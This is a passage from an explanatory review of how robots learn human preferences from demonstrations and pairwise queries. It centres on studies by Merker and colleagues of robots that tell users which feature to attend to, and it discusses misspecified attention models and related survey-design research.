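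The robot can handle either case if it knows which one it is in. Suppose it asks her to focus on the person, but she keeps weighing both features and chooses A 60% of the time. The robot has set its attention value for the laptop to zero, so it can explain her choices only by inferring that she likes the mug closer to the person. From many such answers, it would estimate a weight of −0.4 for distance to the person, when the true weight is 0.8, and it would learn to carry hot coffee towards someone the user wants to protect.

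The reverse mistake exaggerates the weight on the person. Suppose the robot gives no explanation and assumes that she weighs both features, but she looks only at the person and chooses A 31% of the time. If the robot is certain that the laptop's weight is 0.6, her answers fit a weight of 2.0 for the person. The limit on the length of the weight vector rules out 2.0, so the robot could match her answers only by cutting the laptop's weight to less than 0.1.

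None of this would matter if A and B were equally far from the laptop, because her answer would then depend only on the person, whatever else she was looking at. But the explanation removes the robot's reason to pick such pairs. Once the attention value for the laptop is zero, the information-gain rule ignores the laptop, so the robot will pick a pair that differs greatly in distance to the laptop as readily as one that doesn't. A robot could guard against this by choosing pairs that are nearly even on the unnamed features, though this would leave it fewer pairs to choose from.

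### How much damage can a wrong assumption do?

More answers don't necessarily fix a wrong assumption about which features people use. Bower and Balzano simulated people who compared 100 items with ten features but used only one feature in each comparison. As the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 51,200, a learner that knew which feature people used became more accurate, but one that assumed they used all ten did not.

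Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people answer each question correctly. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first, even though most people chose A over B.

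Xing gives each comparison a single attention value, while Merker and colleagues give one to each feature. In both models, choices reveal only the product of attention and the difference in reward. An even split can therefore mean that two options are equally good or that people missed a large difference. Collecting more choices won't show which, so settling the question requires something from outside the choices. To settle it, Merker and colleagues assume that people follow the explanation.

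The robot could check that assumption by measuring more than the click. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, they were substantially more likely to choose it. Judging angles is much simpler than judging robot paths, and people may look longer at something because they are already inclined to choose it. Still, a robot could use eye tracking to see whether the user had looked at the person at all.

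*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs cases where a tiny error in the model of the person leads to an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. It also identifies reasonable conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error. Even under those conditions, treating a feature as invisible when it drove the choice could badly distort the learned reward, because the model error is large.

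*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that is wrong about which options a person could properly evaluate. If a shopper can't judge a cheaper package and buys the flashy one, the robot may conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward, much as in the coffee example. The paper also finds that some wrong assumptions do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

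For explanations, giving unnamed features a low attention value might be a safer error than giving them zero. In the coffee example, an attention value of 0.5 for the laptop would let the robot account for half of the laptop's true influence. If the robot was sure of the laptop's weight, it would estimate 0.2 for the person instead of −0.4, which is still far too low but has the right sign.

### What the informed prior adds in simulation

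Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior without explanations on simulated users who weighed every feature when answering. They used two scenes, the coffee task and one in which a robot arm carried a pointed utensil past a stove and a person, beneath an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features. This made 20 combinations across the two scenes, and the researchers ran each one five times.

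Averaged over all 20, the informed prior recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. An early advantage is useful because few users will want to answer dozens of questions.

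Much of the informed prior's benefit seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about neglected features. Pulling the irrelevant weights towards zero helped by itself, though less than the full informed prior. The Gaussian summary of the belief does not explain the improvement, because it made the standard method worse. Another version kept the standard starting belief but chose questions only for what they would reveal about the underspecified weights. It also learned more slowly than the informed prior, so asking about the right feature is less effective when the robot starts with a false belief about it.

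These simulations favour the method in one respect, because the simulated demonstrators behaved just like those used to compute the reference variances. Both ignored some features completely and attended consistently to the rest. Real people are likely to shift their attention between features and attend only partly to several, so their variances may fall between the two reference curves.

The researchers also ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After ten queries, the informed prior kept the knife away from both. The standard method took it closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods behaved similarly, partly because the available paths already varied a great deal in direction, so even randomly chosen pairs were informative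 about it.

The kitchen also showed how much depends on the way designers define a feature. The robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop. Because a stove is large, the arm could pass close to its edge and still score well. No choice of question or explanation can correct for that, since the robot doesn't measure the distance the user sees.

### When detection goes wrong

The robot sometimes flags a feature that the user had taught well. Its best guess for that feature's weight then drops to zero, and the robot loses the useful information from the demonstrations. In the coffee example, a robot that had correctly learned a weight of 0.6 for distance to the laptop would choose paths as if the laptop didn't matter, until the user's answers rebuilt the estimate.

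In the simulated coffee task, when the demonstrations had neglected the height above the table, the robot flagged at least one feature that they had taught well. Before any queries, the informed prior did worse than a version that received the true list of underspecified features, and the gap showed in the averages for the coffee scene. The robot can recover from this mistake. Because it is now unsure about the feature, it asks about it, and the answers gradually replace the information it discarded. This takes a few extra questions, and the robot sometimes behaves poorly in the meantime.

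If the robot misses a neglected feature, the error looks harder to repair. The robot keeps the misleading estimate from the demonstrations with high confidence, so the information-gain rule places little value on asking about the feature. If the robot gives no explanations, the user's answers still depend on the feature and can slowly shift the estimate. But when it explains its queries, it gives any feature it doesn't name an attention value of zero, so no answer can change the estimate. The same is true of a feature that the user cares about but the language model labeled irrelevant.

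Neither human study tested these failures, because the researchers gave the robot the correct underspecified feature in both. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could revise its list of underspecified features as answers arrive, but they leave this to future work. To catch a missed feature this way, the robot would have to ask at least some questions without an explanation, or with a broader one.

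## Do people who are told what to look at give more useful answers?

Merker and colleagues have run two studies with people on explanations that direct their attention to a feature, one using preference queries and one using demonstrations. In both, the robot learned better goals when it named the feature it was unsure about. In the demonstration study, nearly all of that gain depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The gain in the preference study was very consistent, but explaining a query also changed which paths people saw and how the robot interpreted their clicks, so the study can't show whether the answers themselves got better.

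### How the preference study worked

Twelve people, with an average age of 24, took part in the preference study by Merker and colleagues. They watched pairs of simulated paths for the coffee task side by side, replayed them as often as they liked, and clicked the one they preferred. The researchers used simulated paths because a real robot would have needed a safety filter, which would have limited participants to acceptable paths and kept the robot from learning what they reject.

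The study varied whether the robot started with the informed prior or the standard belief from the demonstrations, and whether it gave an explanation. Every participant went through all four combinations, in an order balanced across the group. Each combination had two tasks, one where the initial demonstrations had neglected the distance to the laptop and one where they had neglected the distance to the person. Each task had ten queries, so each participant answered 80, and the study collected 960 answers in total.

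Before each combination, the researchers reminded participants of the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from the person. Participants also watched three example paths chosen to fit those goals. The researchers gave the explanation once per task, before the first of the ten queries, so participants had to remember it for the rest.

A simulated demonstrator who ignored one feature gave the demonstrations instead of the participants, and every participant began each task from the same starting belief. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the robot was asking about a feature the demonstrator had neglected. The participants had just heard all four goals, so they may have been watching that feature anyway.

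### What the robot learned

After ten queries, the robot chose better paths when it had started with the informed prior, and also when it had given an explanation. The researchers tested both effects with an analysis of variance, which compares the average effect of a change with how much the effect varies between people. The test produces an F value, which is around 1 when there is no effect. It was 126.68 for the prior and 71.92 for the explanation, both far higher than chance would plausibly produce.

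Using both changes improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate gains (F = 15.33, p = 0.002). The table compares the four combinations.

| Starting belief | Explanation | Effect size of the gain in reward over the first row | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | No | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
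| Informed prior | Yes | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across participants. If individual gains follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.55 means that about 94% of people would see some improvement. The effect size is a poor measure of how much better the robot behaves, because even a tiny gain has a large effect size if everyone gets almost the same one. The design also made the gains more uniform, since all 12 people had the same goals and the robot started each task with the same belief.

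The explanation alone and the informed prior alone gave about the same benefit (p = 0.976 for the difference). A robot without an informed prior might therefore get much of the same benefit if its designer added one sentence to its instructions. The statistics support generalising to other people, but not to other starting demonstrations, because each task used only one simulated set. Other demonstrations might have misled the robot less and left less to correct.

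### Effort, ease and understanding

Explanations also reduced participants' reported workload. After each combination, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and perceived success. The average score fell from about 25 without explanations to about 17 with them (F = 16.37, p = 0.002). The informed prior made no difference to workload.

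Even the higher figure is low. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews 19 articles that used a set of simulated cockpit tasks. Their average scores on the same index were 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones, so comparing two coffee paths without help was about as demanding as the easy cockpit tasks. An explanation might save more effort when there are more features to watch, but the coffee-path study didn't test this.

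Participants also found the queries easier to answer when they had an explanation (F = 15.31, p = 0.002), and they reported a better understanding of what the queries were for (F = 6.66, p = 0.026). The second result is unsurprising because one of its two questionnaire items was "I understood what each query was trying to learn", and the explanation had just told participants what the robot was uncertain about. The results for ease and workload would remain significant after a simple correction for testing four subjective outcomes, which requires a p-value below 0.0125, but the result for understanding would not.

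Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the "expression" scale, which was meant to measure whether people felt they could tell the robot what it needed to learn (F = 2.96, p = 0.113). But the items asked whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether the robot wasted queries on things that didn't matter. Someone could feel unable to get a point across and still agree that the queries were about important things.

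The overall rankings showed no significant preference either (p = 0.231), although both versions with explanations had better average ranks than both versions without. Some participants liked the guidance, while others wanted to balance all four goals themselves.

With 12 participants, these null results are weak evidence that explanations make no difference. The effect on the expression scale was about half a standard deviation. A study would need about 34 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

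### The demonstration study

The earlier study used a real robot arm and asked for demonstrations instead of choices. Merker and colleagues recruited 12 people, most of whom had some experience with robots. Participants guided the arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee to the edge of a table, and each gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions:

- **No guidance:** The robot simply asked to see how to move the mug.
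- **Watching the robot:** The robot first carried out the task as it currently understood it, then asked for demonstrations.
- **Explanation:** The robot said which feature it was uncertain about and asked for demonstrations that focused on that feature.

As in the preference study, participants knew all four goals, and the robot combined their answers with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the reward of the paths the robot would choose. They scaled rewards so that the worst and best available paths differed by 1.

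On that scale, the average change was −0.018 with no guidance, −0.016 after watching the robot and +0.021 with an explanation. The explanation condition was significantly better than each of the other two (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other. The changes were only about 2% of the full range. Without an explanation, three more demonstrations left the robot slightly worse than before.

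The instructions may have made the condition without guidance harder than ordinary teaching. Merker and colleagues told participants to focus throughout on "just what the robot doesn't understand". Without guidance, they had no way to know what the robot didn't understand.

The explanations did not significantly reduce workload in this study, possibly because guiding the arm took similar physical effort in every condition. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching the robot found it easier to make a small correction to an existing path than to respond to an abstract statement. When the researchers later compared explained demonstrations with explained preference queries, participants rated physical demand at 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for queries, but overall workload didn't differ significantly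 between the two groups.

### Most of the gain depended on the robot's interpretation

The main comparison changed both what people were told and how the robot modeled their attention. In the explanation condition, the robot used a high attention value for the named feature and a low one for the others, on the assumption that people had concentrated on the named feature. In the other two conditions, it used the same attention value for every feature.

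To separate the two changes, Merker and colleagues reprocessed the demonstrations, this time treating all features equally. The average change in the explanation condition fell from +0.021 to −0.017, almost identical to the results without guidance (−0.018) and after watching the robot (−0.016). Under this ordinary method, demonstrations that followed an explanation were no more useful than the rest.

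The researchers also applied the special attention values to every condition. This substantially narrowed the gap between the explanation condition and the other two, and the remaining differences were not significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The explanation condition still had the best average, and a study with 12 participants could miss a modest advantage.

The special values might help without an explanation partly because they also change how the robot treats the original demonstrations. The robot stops relying on those demonstrations for the neglected feature, which it can do as soon as it detects the problem, without telling anyone. The study switched this correction on and off together with the assumption about the new demonstrations, so it can't show how much each contributed.

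An explanation could help the robot interpret people's answers even if no single answer became more accurate. As the earlier two-feature example showed, the same clicks can lead the robot to a right or a wrong weight depending on what it assumes the user considered. Chan and colleagues argue that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. An explanation could instead make people's attention more predictable, but this would help only if they considered the features the robot assumed they did.

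### People did change their behaviour

The demonstrations suggest that many participants followed the request. Merker and colleagues measured how much participants differed from one another on each feature. When the robot named the distance to the person, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance, and the spread in the mug's tilt was 1.9 times as large. When the robot named the laptop, the spreads in distance to the person and in tilt both doubled. The researchers think people relaxed their control of the features the robot hadn't mentioned.

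But the explanation did not make people more consistent on the named feature. The average distance from the named object barely changed, and its spread grew by a factor of 4.5 in the person task and 2.2 in the laptop task. The explanation directed people's attention to a feature without making clear what they should show, and the researchers found that people had understood it in two ways. Some thought they should show a safe working distance and moved closer to the object, while others thought they should keep the mug as far away as possible.

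This also makes the wider spread on the other features harder to interpret. Participants may have paid less attention to those features, but the spread could have other causes. A person who steers far around the laptop will usually change the mug's distance from everything else on the table. Participants could also choose among eight end positions, and an explanation might have led them to choose different ones.

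Participants' own reports are clearer evidence. Each condition had 24 reports, one per person and task. With no guidance, participants said they had emphasised the neglected feature in 20 cases, always along with others. With an explanation, they said they had emphasised it in 23 cases, including 12 where they emphasised it alone. After watching the robot, they missed the feature in nine cases, compared with one after an explanation, so seeing the robot's mistake guided them less reliably than a sentence naming it.

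Most people already had the neglected feature in mind, so these reports suggest that the explanation mostly got them to set other features aside. The reports also show that the robot's assumption was only partly right, because people still emphasised something else in nearly half of the cases. Self-reports can be wrong, as the choice-blindness experiment showed, and these participants knew what the robot had asked them to do. Even so, the reports give a reason to suspect that the unnamed features had some influence on people's choices in the preference study.

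### The preference study can't separate the causes

The preference study has no equivalent of the reanalysis of the demonstrations. In the method that Merker and colleagues describe, an explanation changes what the participant reads, how the robot interprets her click and which pairs of paths it shows her. The study didn't test the message separately from the other two changes, and crossing the explanation with the informed prior doesn't separate them either. The significant effect of the explanation is therefore the combined effect of all three changes.

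A separate experiment shows that changing the pairs can matter a great deal. *CRED* (2026) tested a method that takes several possible sets of weights, finds the best path for each, and shows the user the most informative pair of paths. The method also varies the surroundings to make the differences clearer. None of the methods compared included explanations. On each of two tasks, 25 participants answered six queries per method, with goals assigned by the researchers.

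Participants rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6 for the new method, against 4.5 and 5 for two older ones. They also reported less workload with the new method. In a navigation task, the correlation between the learned and assigned rewards was 0.78, against 0.57 and 0.38 for the older methods. In a task much like the coffee one, it was 0.97, against 0.75 and 0.51, though the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not significant. Better pairs can therefore produce the same kinds of benefit that the preference study found, without any message.

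In the preference study, the informed prior also affected which pairs people saw, but it didn't reduce workload or make the queries significantly easier. This suggests that the message itself saved effort. But the explanation's effect on ease depended on the robot's starting belief (p = 0.025). Participants read the same words with either belief, so if this result isn't a fluke, the pairs probably had some influence too.

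The simulations give the best indirect evidence that the message improved people's answers. Merker and colleagues simulated users who weighed all the features properly without an explanation and considered only the named features with one. When the robot started from the standard belief, it eventually learned less with explanations than without them. With real people and the same standard belief, explanations helped. The results may differ because real people weigh features less well than the simulated users without guidance, so they have more to gain from a message.

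This inference is tentative because the simulations and the human study also differed in other ways. The simulations averaged over every choice of one or two neglected features and several sets of demonstrations, while the human study used two neglected features and one set of demonstrations for each. A direct test would be to simulate users who start with the same beliefs as the human participants and see whether the explanation still makes learning worse.

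### How far do the results generalise?

Both studies gave participants their goals, so a message about the laptop only had to remind them of something they had heard minutes earlier. Explanations could help people with their own goals more, because nobody has given them a list, or less, because knowing which features to look at doesn't tell them what they want.

The explanations were also always correct, so it remains unknown whether the benefit would outweigh the detection mistakes of a real robot.

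The samples were small even for this field. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) reviewed collections of human-robot studies and found that the typical sample was already too small to detect small or moderate effects reliably. The median ranged from 21 to 37 people in the collections that reported one. Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. One team they describe doubted its result from 42 people and repeated the work with 140, 200 and 396. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original findings.

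The main result of the preference study is less vulnerable to this problem than the sample size suggests. Each person took part in every condition, which removes much of the noise caused by differences between people, and an F value of 71.92 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The effect on understanding is less certain. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that a researcher who runs five tests at the usual 5% threshold has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The same MIT group ran both studies, with similar tasks and wording, so an independent replication would add more than another small study from that group.

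Both studies measured recovered reward, which depends on the starting belief, the pairs and the interpretation as well as the answers. Because the goals were assigned, the researchers could have scored each of the 960 clicks in the preference study as right or wrong. The published results don't include those scores, so they don't directly measure whether the explanation made individual answers more accurate.

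### An experiment that would separate answers from interpretation

Merker and colleagues could process the answers they already have twice, as they did with the demonstrations, once assuming that all features counted and once assuming that only the neglected one did. If answers from participants who received explanations led to better rewards under both assumptions, the way the answers were interpreted could not be the only reason. But participants with and without explanations saw different pairs, so a new experiment would still have to rule out the pairs as the cause.

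The new experiment would use pairs that the researchers choose in advance. Half of the participants would see a given pair with the message and half without it, and everyone would see some pairs of each kind. The researchers could then compare answers to identical questions and run both sets through both interpretations:

| | Robot assumes all features counted | Robot assumes only the named feature counted |
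|---|---|---|
| **No message** | Baseline | Effect of interpretation alone |
| **Message** | Effect of changed answers alone | Effect of both |

If the message improves people's answers, the robot should learn more in the lower left cell than in the upper left one. If the benefit comes only from how the robot interprets the answers, those two cells should be about equal, and the right-hand column should be better. If only the lower right cell shows a benefit, the robot needs both the message and the matching assumption. Running the learner a second time on the same answers requires no extra participants.

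Half of the fixed pairs could come from the rule that assumes people consider everything, and half from the rule that assumes they consider only the named feature. Comparing the two halves would show how much easier or more informative one rule's pairs are than the other's. In some pairs, the path that is better on the named feature should be worse overall. Otherwise, a participant who ignored the other three goals could appear perfectly accurate.

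The researchers would measure accuracy directly by scoring each click against the assigned goals. A second message, similar in length to the explanation, could leave out the feature and just ask people to compare the paths carefully. If this message worked as well as the explanation, the benefit would come from a general reminder to pay attention. It would also help if participants gave their own demonstrations first, so that the robot could name a feature they had actually neglected.

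## What is lost when people judge only the named features?

An explanation can help a robot learn more about one feature without showing how much that feature should matter relative to the others. In the earlier two-feature example, option A was ahead by 2 on distance to the laptop and option B was ahead by 1 on distance to the person. Suppose two users both give distance to the person a weight of 0.8, but the first gives distance to the laptop a weight of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.6. If both consider only distance to the person, as the robot asks, A is behind by 0.8 for each of them, and each chooses B 69% of the time.

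If the two users judge everything, A's advantage is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4 for the first user and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 = +0.4 for the second. The first user then chooses B about 60% of the time, and the second chooses A about 60% of the time. The robot should carry the mug differently for these two people, but it could not learn this from any number of answers about the person alone.

### Putting features on a common scale

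The robot might already know the laptop's weight from demonstrations, but it would have to combine that weight with one learned from a different kind of evidence. When someone judges a single feature, her choices show which direction she prefers, and only her consistency shows how strongly. But her consistency also depends on how easy the question is. Suppose looking at one feature makes the choice so easy that the second user picks B 83% of the time instead of 69%. The robot would infer a weight of 1.6 for the person, twice the real one. Even with the correct laptop weight of 0.6, it would calculate A's advantage as 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 and choose the wrong path for her.

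Decision analysts face the same problem when they ask people about one attribute at a time. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, describe a standard method that scores each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. An analyst can find the scores in between by asking about that attribute alone, for example whether someone would take a middling level for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. These answers don't show whether going from worst to best matters more on one attribute than on another. To put the attributes on a common scale, the analyst has to ask questions about complete options, which Braziunas and Boutilier call "unavoidable".

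### Simulated users who follow the explanation exactly

Merker and colleagues simulated users who judge only the named features, in the same coffee and stove scenes they used to test the informed prior.

When the demonstrations neglected one feature, a robot that combined the informed prior with explanations performed best after a few queries and then got worse. This happened even when the robot knew which feature had been neglected, so detection errors weren't the cause. With two neglected features, the robot performed about as well with explanations as without them.

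When the robot started from the standard belief, it stopped improving at a lower level with explanations than without them. This was true in both scenes and with either number of neglected features.

### Why more answers made the robot worse

Explained answers can directly change only the named weight, which starts at zero in the informed prior and grows as the answers accumulate. But the squares of all the weights can add up to at most 1, so as the named weight grows, the well-taught weights eventually have to shrink.

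Suppose a user gives each of the four coffee features a weight of 0.5, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. Distance to the person was neglected in the demonstrations, so the robot starts with a weight of 0 for that feature and, say, 0.58 for each of the others. Raising the person's weight to 0.5 lowers the other three to 0.5, which matches the user's weights. If the person's weight rises further to 0.9, only 0.19 of the total is left for the other three squares, and those weights fall to about 0.25 each. The robot then counts distance to the person 3.6 times as much as the mug's tilt, although the user counts them equally.

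The weight can easily overshoot like this when the questions are clear. If two paths differ by 6 on distance to the person, this user picks the farther one 95% of the time, so there is a 62% chance that she does so in all ten queries. After ten matching answers, larger weights fit better, up to the largest the cap allows. The robot averages over many plausible weights, so its estimate would be a little below the cap, but none of the answers would favor a smaller weight. Without an explanation, she would sometimes accept a path nearer the person to keep the mug upright, and those choices would be evidence against a weight of 0.9.

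Removing the cap wouldn't supply the missing information. Under the informed prior, every allowed value of the neglected weight is equally plausible, so after ten matching answers only the cap stops the estimate from growing indefinitely.

Explanations probably did less harm with two neglected features because the robot could still learn a trade-off from the answers. A user asked to consider both the person and the laptop has to weigh one against the other. With only one named feature, the robot has little left to learn once it knows which direction the user prefers.

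The standard belief can also give false weights to irrelevant features, such as when it includes a preference for paths near the apple that the user doesn't have. Ordinary answers gradually correct these weights because the user's choices don't depend on the irrelevant features, but explained answers can't correct them directly.

### Do real people ignore everything else?

Each task in the preference study had one neglected feature. The simulated robot got worse in that situation, yet explanations still improved the learned reward after ten queries in the study. Participants may have kept weighing the other goals. In their earlier work on demonstrations, Merker and colleagues call it conservative to simulate people who ignore every unnamed feature, because real people may only give those features less priority. Or the robot may have passed its best point by the tenth query but still been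 ahead of the version without explanations. The published tests compare rewards only after the tenth answer, so they don't show which reason is right.

Participants' comments suggest that they read the request in different ways. One told Merker and colleagues that a cue about which feature to attend to was helpful, and another found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what was unclear to it. A third wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and a fourth "liked balancing the [features]" without guidance. These remarks were selected from a group of 12, so they don't show how common each view was.

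The third participant's doubt is reasonable, because the only instruction in the message was to "focus on this feature". It was unclear whether to ignore the other three goals, which the researchers had just repeated. Anyone who kept balancing all four goals gave answers that contained the trade-off information the robot needed, but the robot's method couldn't use it.

### Widening the set of named features

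Merker and colleagues suggest naming more features as the robot becomes less uncertain. The robot might begin with "focus on the distance to the person" and later ask about the person and the laptop together. Adding only the laptop could be enough if the demonstrations had already shown how it compares with height and tilt, because comparing the person with the laptop would then connect all four weights.

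The researchers haven't tested this. They note that it would be easy to simulate, but that only studies with people could show when to widen the request and whether changing it partway through would make the queries harder to answer or understand.

Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022) provide some related evidence on changing instructions partway through a survey. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences*, they asked people from 960 Ethiopian farm households to make 12 choices between livestock markets with different facilities and fees. After the sixth choice, interviewers said that some earlier respondents hadn't paid attention to all the services, and asked people to consider every one.

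The researchers used statistical models to sort respondents by which features their choices seemed to ignore. In the models that allowed for people ignoring two features at once, the estimated share who considered every feature rose from 6.3% before the reminder to 18.0% after it. In the simpler models, that share stayed below 1%, though the share ignoring only the fee fell from 77% to 49%. The paper's text gives the rise to 18.0% as starting from 0.61%, but that starting figure comes from a simpler model.

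Everyone received the reminder at the same point, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change. Even on the more favourable estimate, about four in five people still ignored at least one feature. A robot that asks users to consider more features therefore shouldn't assume that they are weighing all of them.

### Alternating narrow and complete questions

A robot could also explain only some queries. In the simplest version, it would explain the first few, while it is learning which direction the user prefers, and then stop. Merker and colleagues compared only robots that explained every query with robots that explained none.

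Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, ran the closest test of a mixture, using simulated users choosing rental cars and apartments. They compared strategies that used only questions about small groups of attributes with strategies that also used questions about complete options. They measured regret, the most a user could lose by accepting the system's recommendation, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's preferences. In the car problem, which had 26 attributes, most strategies cut regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even if they used only questions about small groups. Only the strategies that included questions about complete options reduced it to zero.

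This supports starting with narrow questions and adding complete ones when the balance matters. But Braziunas and Boutilier fixed the related attributes at stated levels when asking a narrow question, while the robot's explained queries let the other features vary and rely on the user to disregard them.

Survey designers can avoid that reliance with *partial-profile* questions, which vary only a few attributes at a time and keep the rest constant. *Simulated Annealing for Model‐Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* describes this method. Someone who judges only the varying attributes then reaches the same answer as someone who judges everything. Changing which attributes vary from question to question can reveal the trade-offs between them. In one survey in the study protocol *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany*, participants see five of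 11 descriptive attributes at a time. The survey tells them that the hidden attributes stay at a fixed level, and every participant sees all 11 by the end.

Robot paths are harder to control in this way, because moving the mug away from one object usually moves it closer to another. In the kitchen that Merker and colleagues modelled, few of the available paths stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so fewer pairs of paths could teach the robot to balance the two. Dropping the explanation would help little if the robot had no suitable pairs to show.

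Complete questions may also be more tiring. *Use of a Discrete Choice Experiment to Inform De-implementation of Mammography Overscreening* gave US women aged 70 and over 12 partial questions and three complete ones. More of the women answered all A or all B on the complete questions, which also gave less precise results. This may reflect lower engagement, but the small number of complete questions alone could explain it. A person answering at random would choose the same letter on all three complete questions 25% of the time, but on all 12 partial questions only 0.05% of the time.

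### Asking for extra attention

The mildest change would be to reword the instruction, for example to "please pay particular attention to the distance to the person, but keep weighing the other goals". This would suit participants who wanted to balance the features themselves, and their answers would again depend on the trade-off. Suppose the two users from the start of this section respond by giving the laptop half its usual influence. The first then chooses A 35% of the time and the second 45%. These answers are closer together than the 40% and 60% they would give if they judged everything, but they are no longer identical.

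The robot would need a matching attention value of 0.5 for the laptop, and it can't learn that value from the same choices. Merker and colleagues didn't test a softer message or a softer attention value with preference queries.

An experiment with assigned goals could measure how much the unnamed features still influence people's choices. The researchers would know the participants' intended weights, so they could estimate this influence from the choices. If people with the second user's weights chose A 45% of the time after reading the softer message, the attention value for the laptop would be 0.5. If they chose it 31% of the time, they would be treating "particular attention" as an instruction to ignore the laptop.

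## Do the wording of the question and the information shown with it change the answers?

Researchers have also varied the wording of the question in a preference query and the facts shown beside it. Changing either can alter people's choices even when the options stay the same. The effect is large when a number on the screen more or less gives the answer, and hard to detect when only a few words change. None of these experiments named a feature that people were neglecting, so they provide related evidence but do not test explanations that direct attention.

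### What robots told the people they asked for help

The earliest work used questions with right answers. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) examined whether the way a robot asks a question affects how accurately people answer. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) listed what earlier systems had most often added to their requests. Some systems stated their uncertainty, offered a predicted answer or asked for feedback, and they differed in the amount and level of context they gave.

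In 2012 Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey tested combinations of four kinds of information that a robot could give with its question: its surroundings, its best guess, its uncertainty about that guess, and information about its sensors. A toy robot watched people build with blocks and asked about the shapes, and a larger mobile robot asked people where it was. Operators secretly controlled both robots. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the one that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best.

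*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the work, reports 48 participants. They worked under time pressure and could ignore the robot. According to the post, they answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to be aware that it was uncertain. If that is right, the sentence in the coffee study about what the robot "is uncertain about" might have helped a little even without the request to focus. But naming a block is a factual task, and extra care may help less with a question of preference.

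A robot may not need to state its uncertainty. In *Here's What I've Learned*, when the robot chose its questions to be revealing, participants could tell from the questions alone which preferences it was still unsure about.

### Two ways to judge the same path

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, released in 2025 and revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model. Researchers usually look for a better model when the choices don't fit.

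The standard model assumes that people compare *partial return*, which is the reward collected along the path they see. This makes sense for complete paths. But algorithms often show short clips, and someone watching a clip may also care where it is heading. *Regret* measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When every move has a predictable result, it is:

regret = best total from the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

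In the paper's driving example, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a red marker, which ends the drive. Of the two paths compared, one has the higher score so far and the other shows the best driving. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the car starts five moves from the marker and each clip shows three moves. On path A, the car drives directly away from the marker and lands on a coin with its third move. On path B, it drives towards the marker and finds no coin.

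| | Score so far | Best total from there | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |
| Path B | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

A's partial return (its score so far) is 1 point higher than B's, but B's regret is 5 points lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who compares partial returns chooses A 73% of the time, while a person who compares regret chooses A less than 1% of the time, even though both value moves, coins and the marker in the same way.

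If a person who judges by regret chooses B, an algorithm that assumes partial return will wrongly infer that she dislikes coins. Both clips have three moves and neither reaches the marker, so the coin is the only difference in reward between them. She hasn't overlooked anything, so asking her to pay attention to the coin wouldn't help.

The two measures agree when both paths start in the same place and finish the task, so the distinction shouldn't matter for complete coffee paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it also mostly disappears for language models, because annotators usually compare single responses.

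### Four experiments with a delivery game

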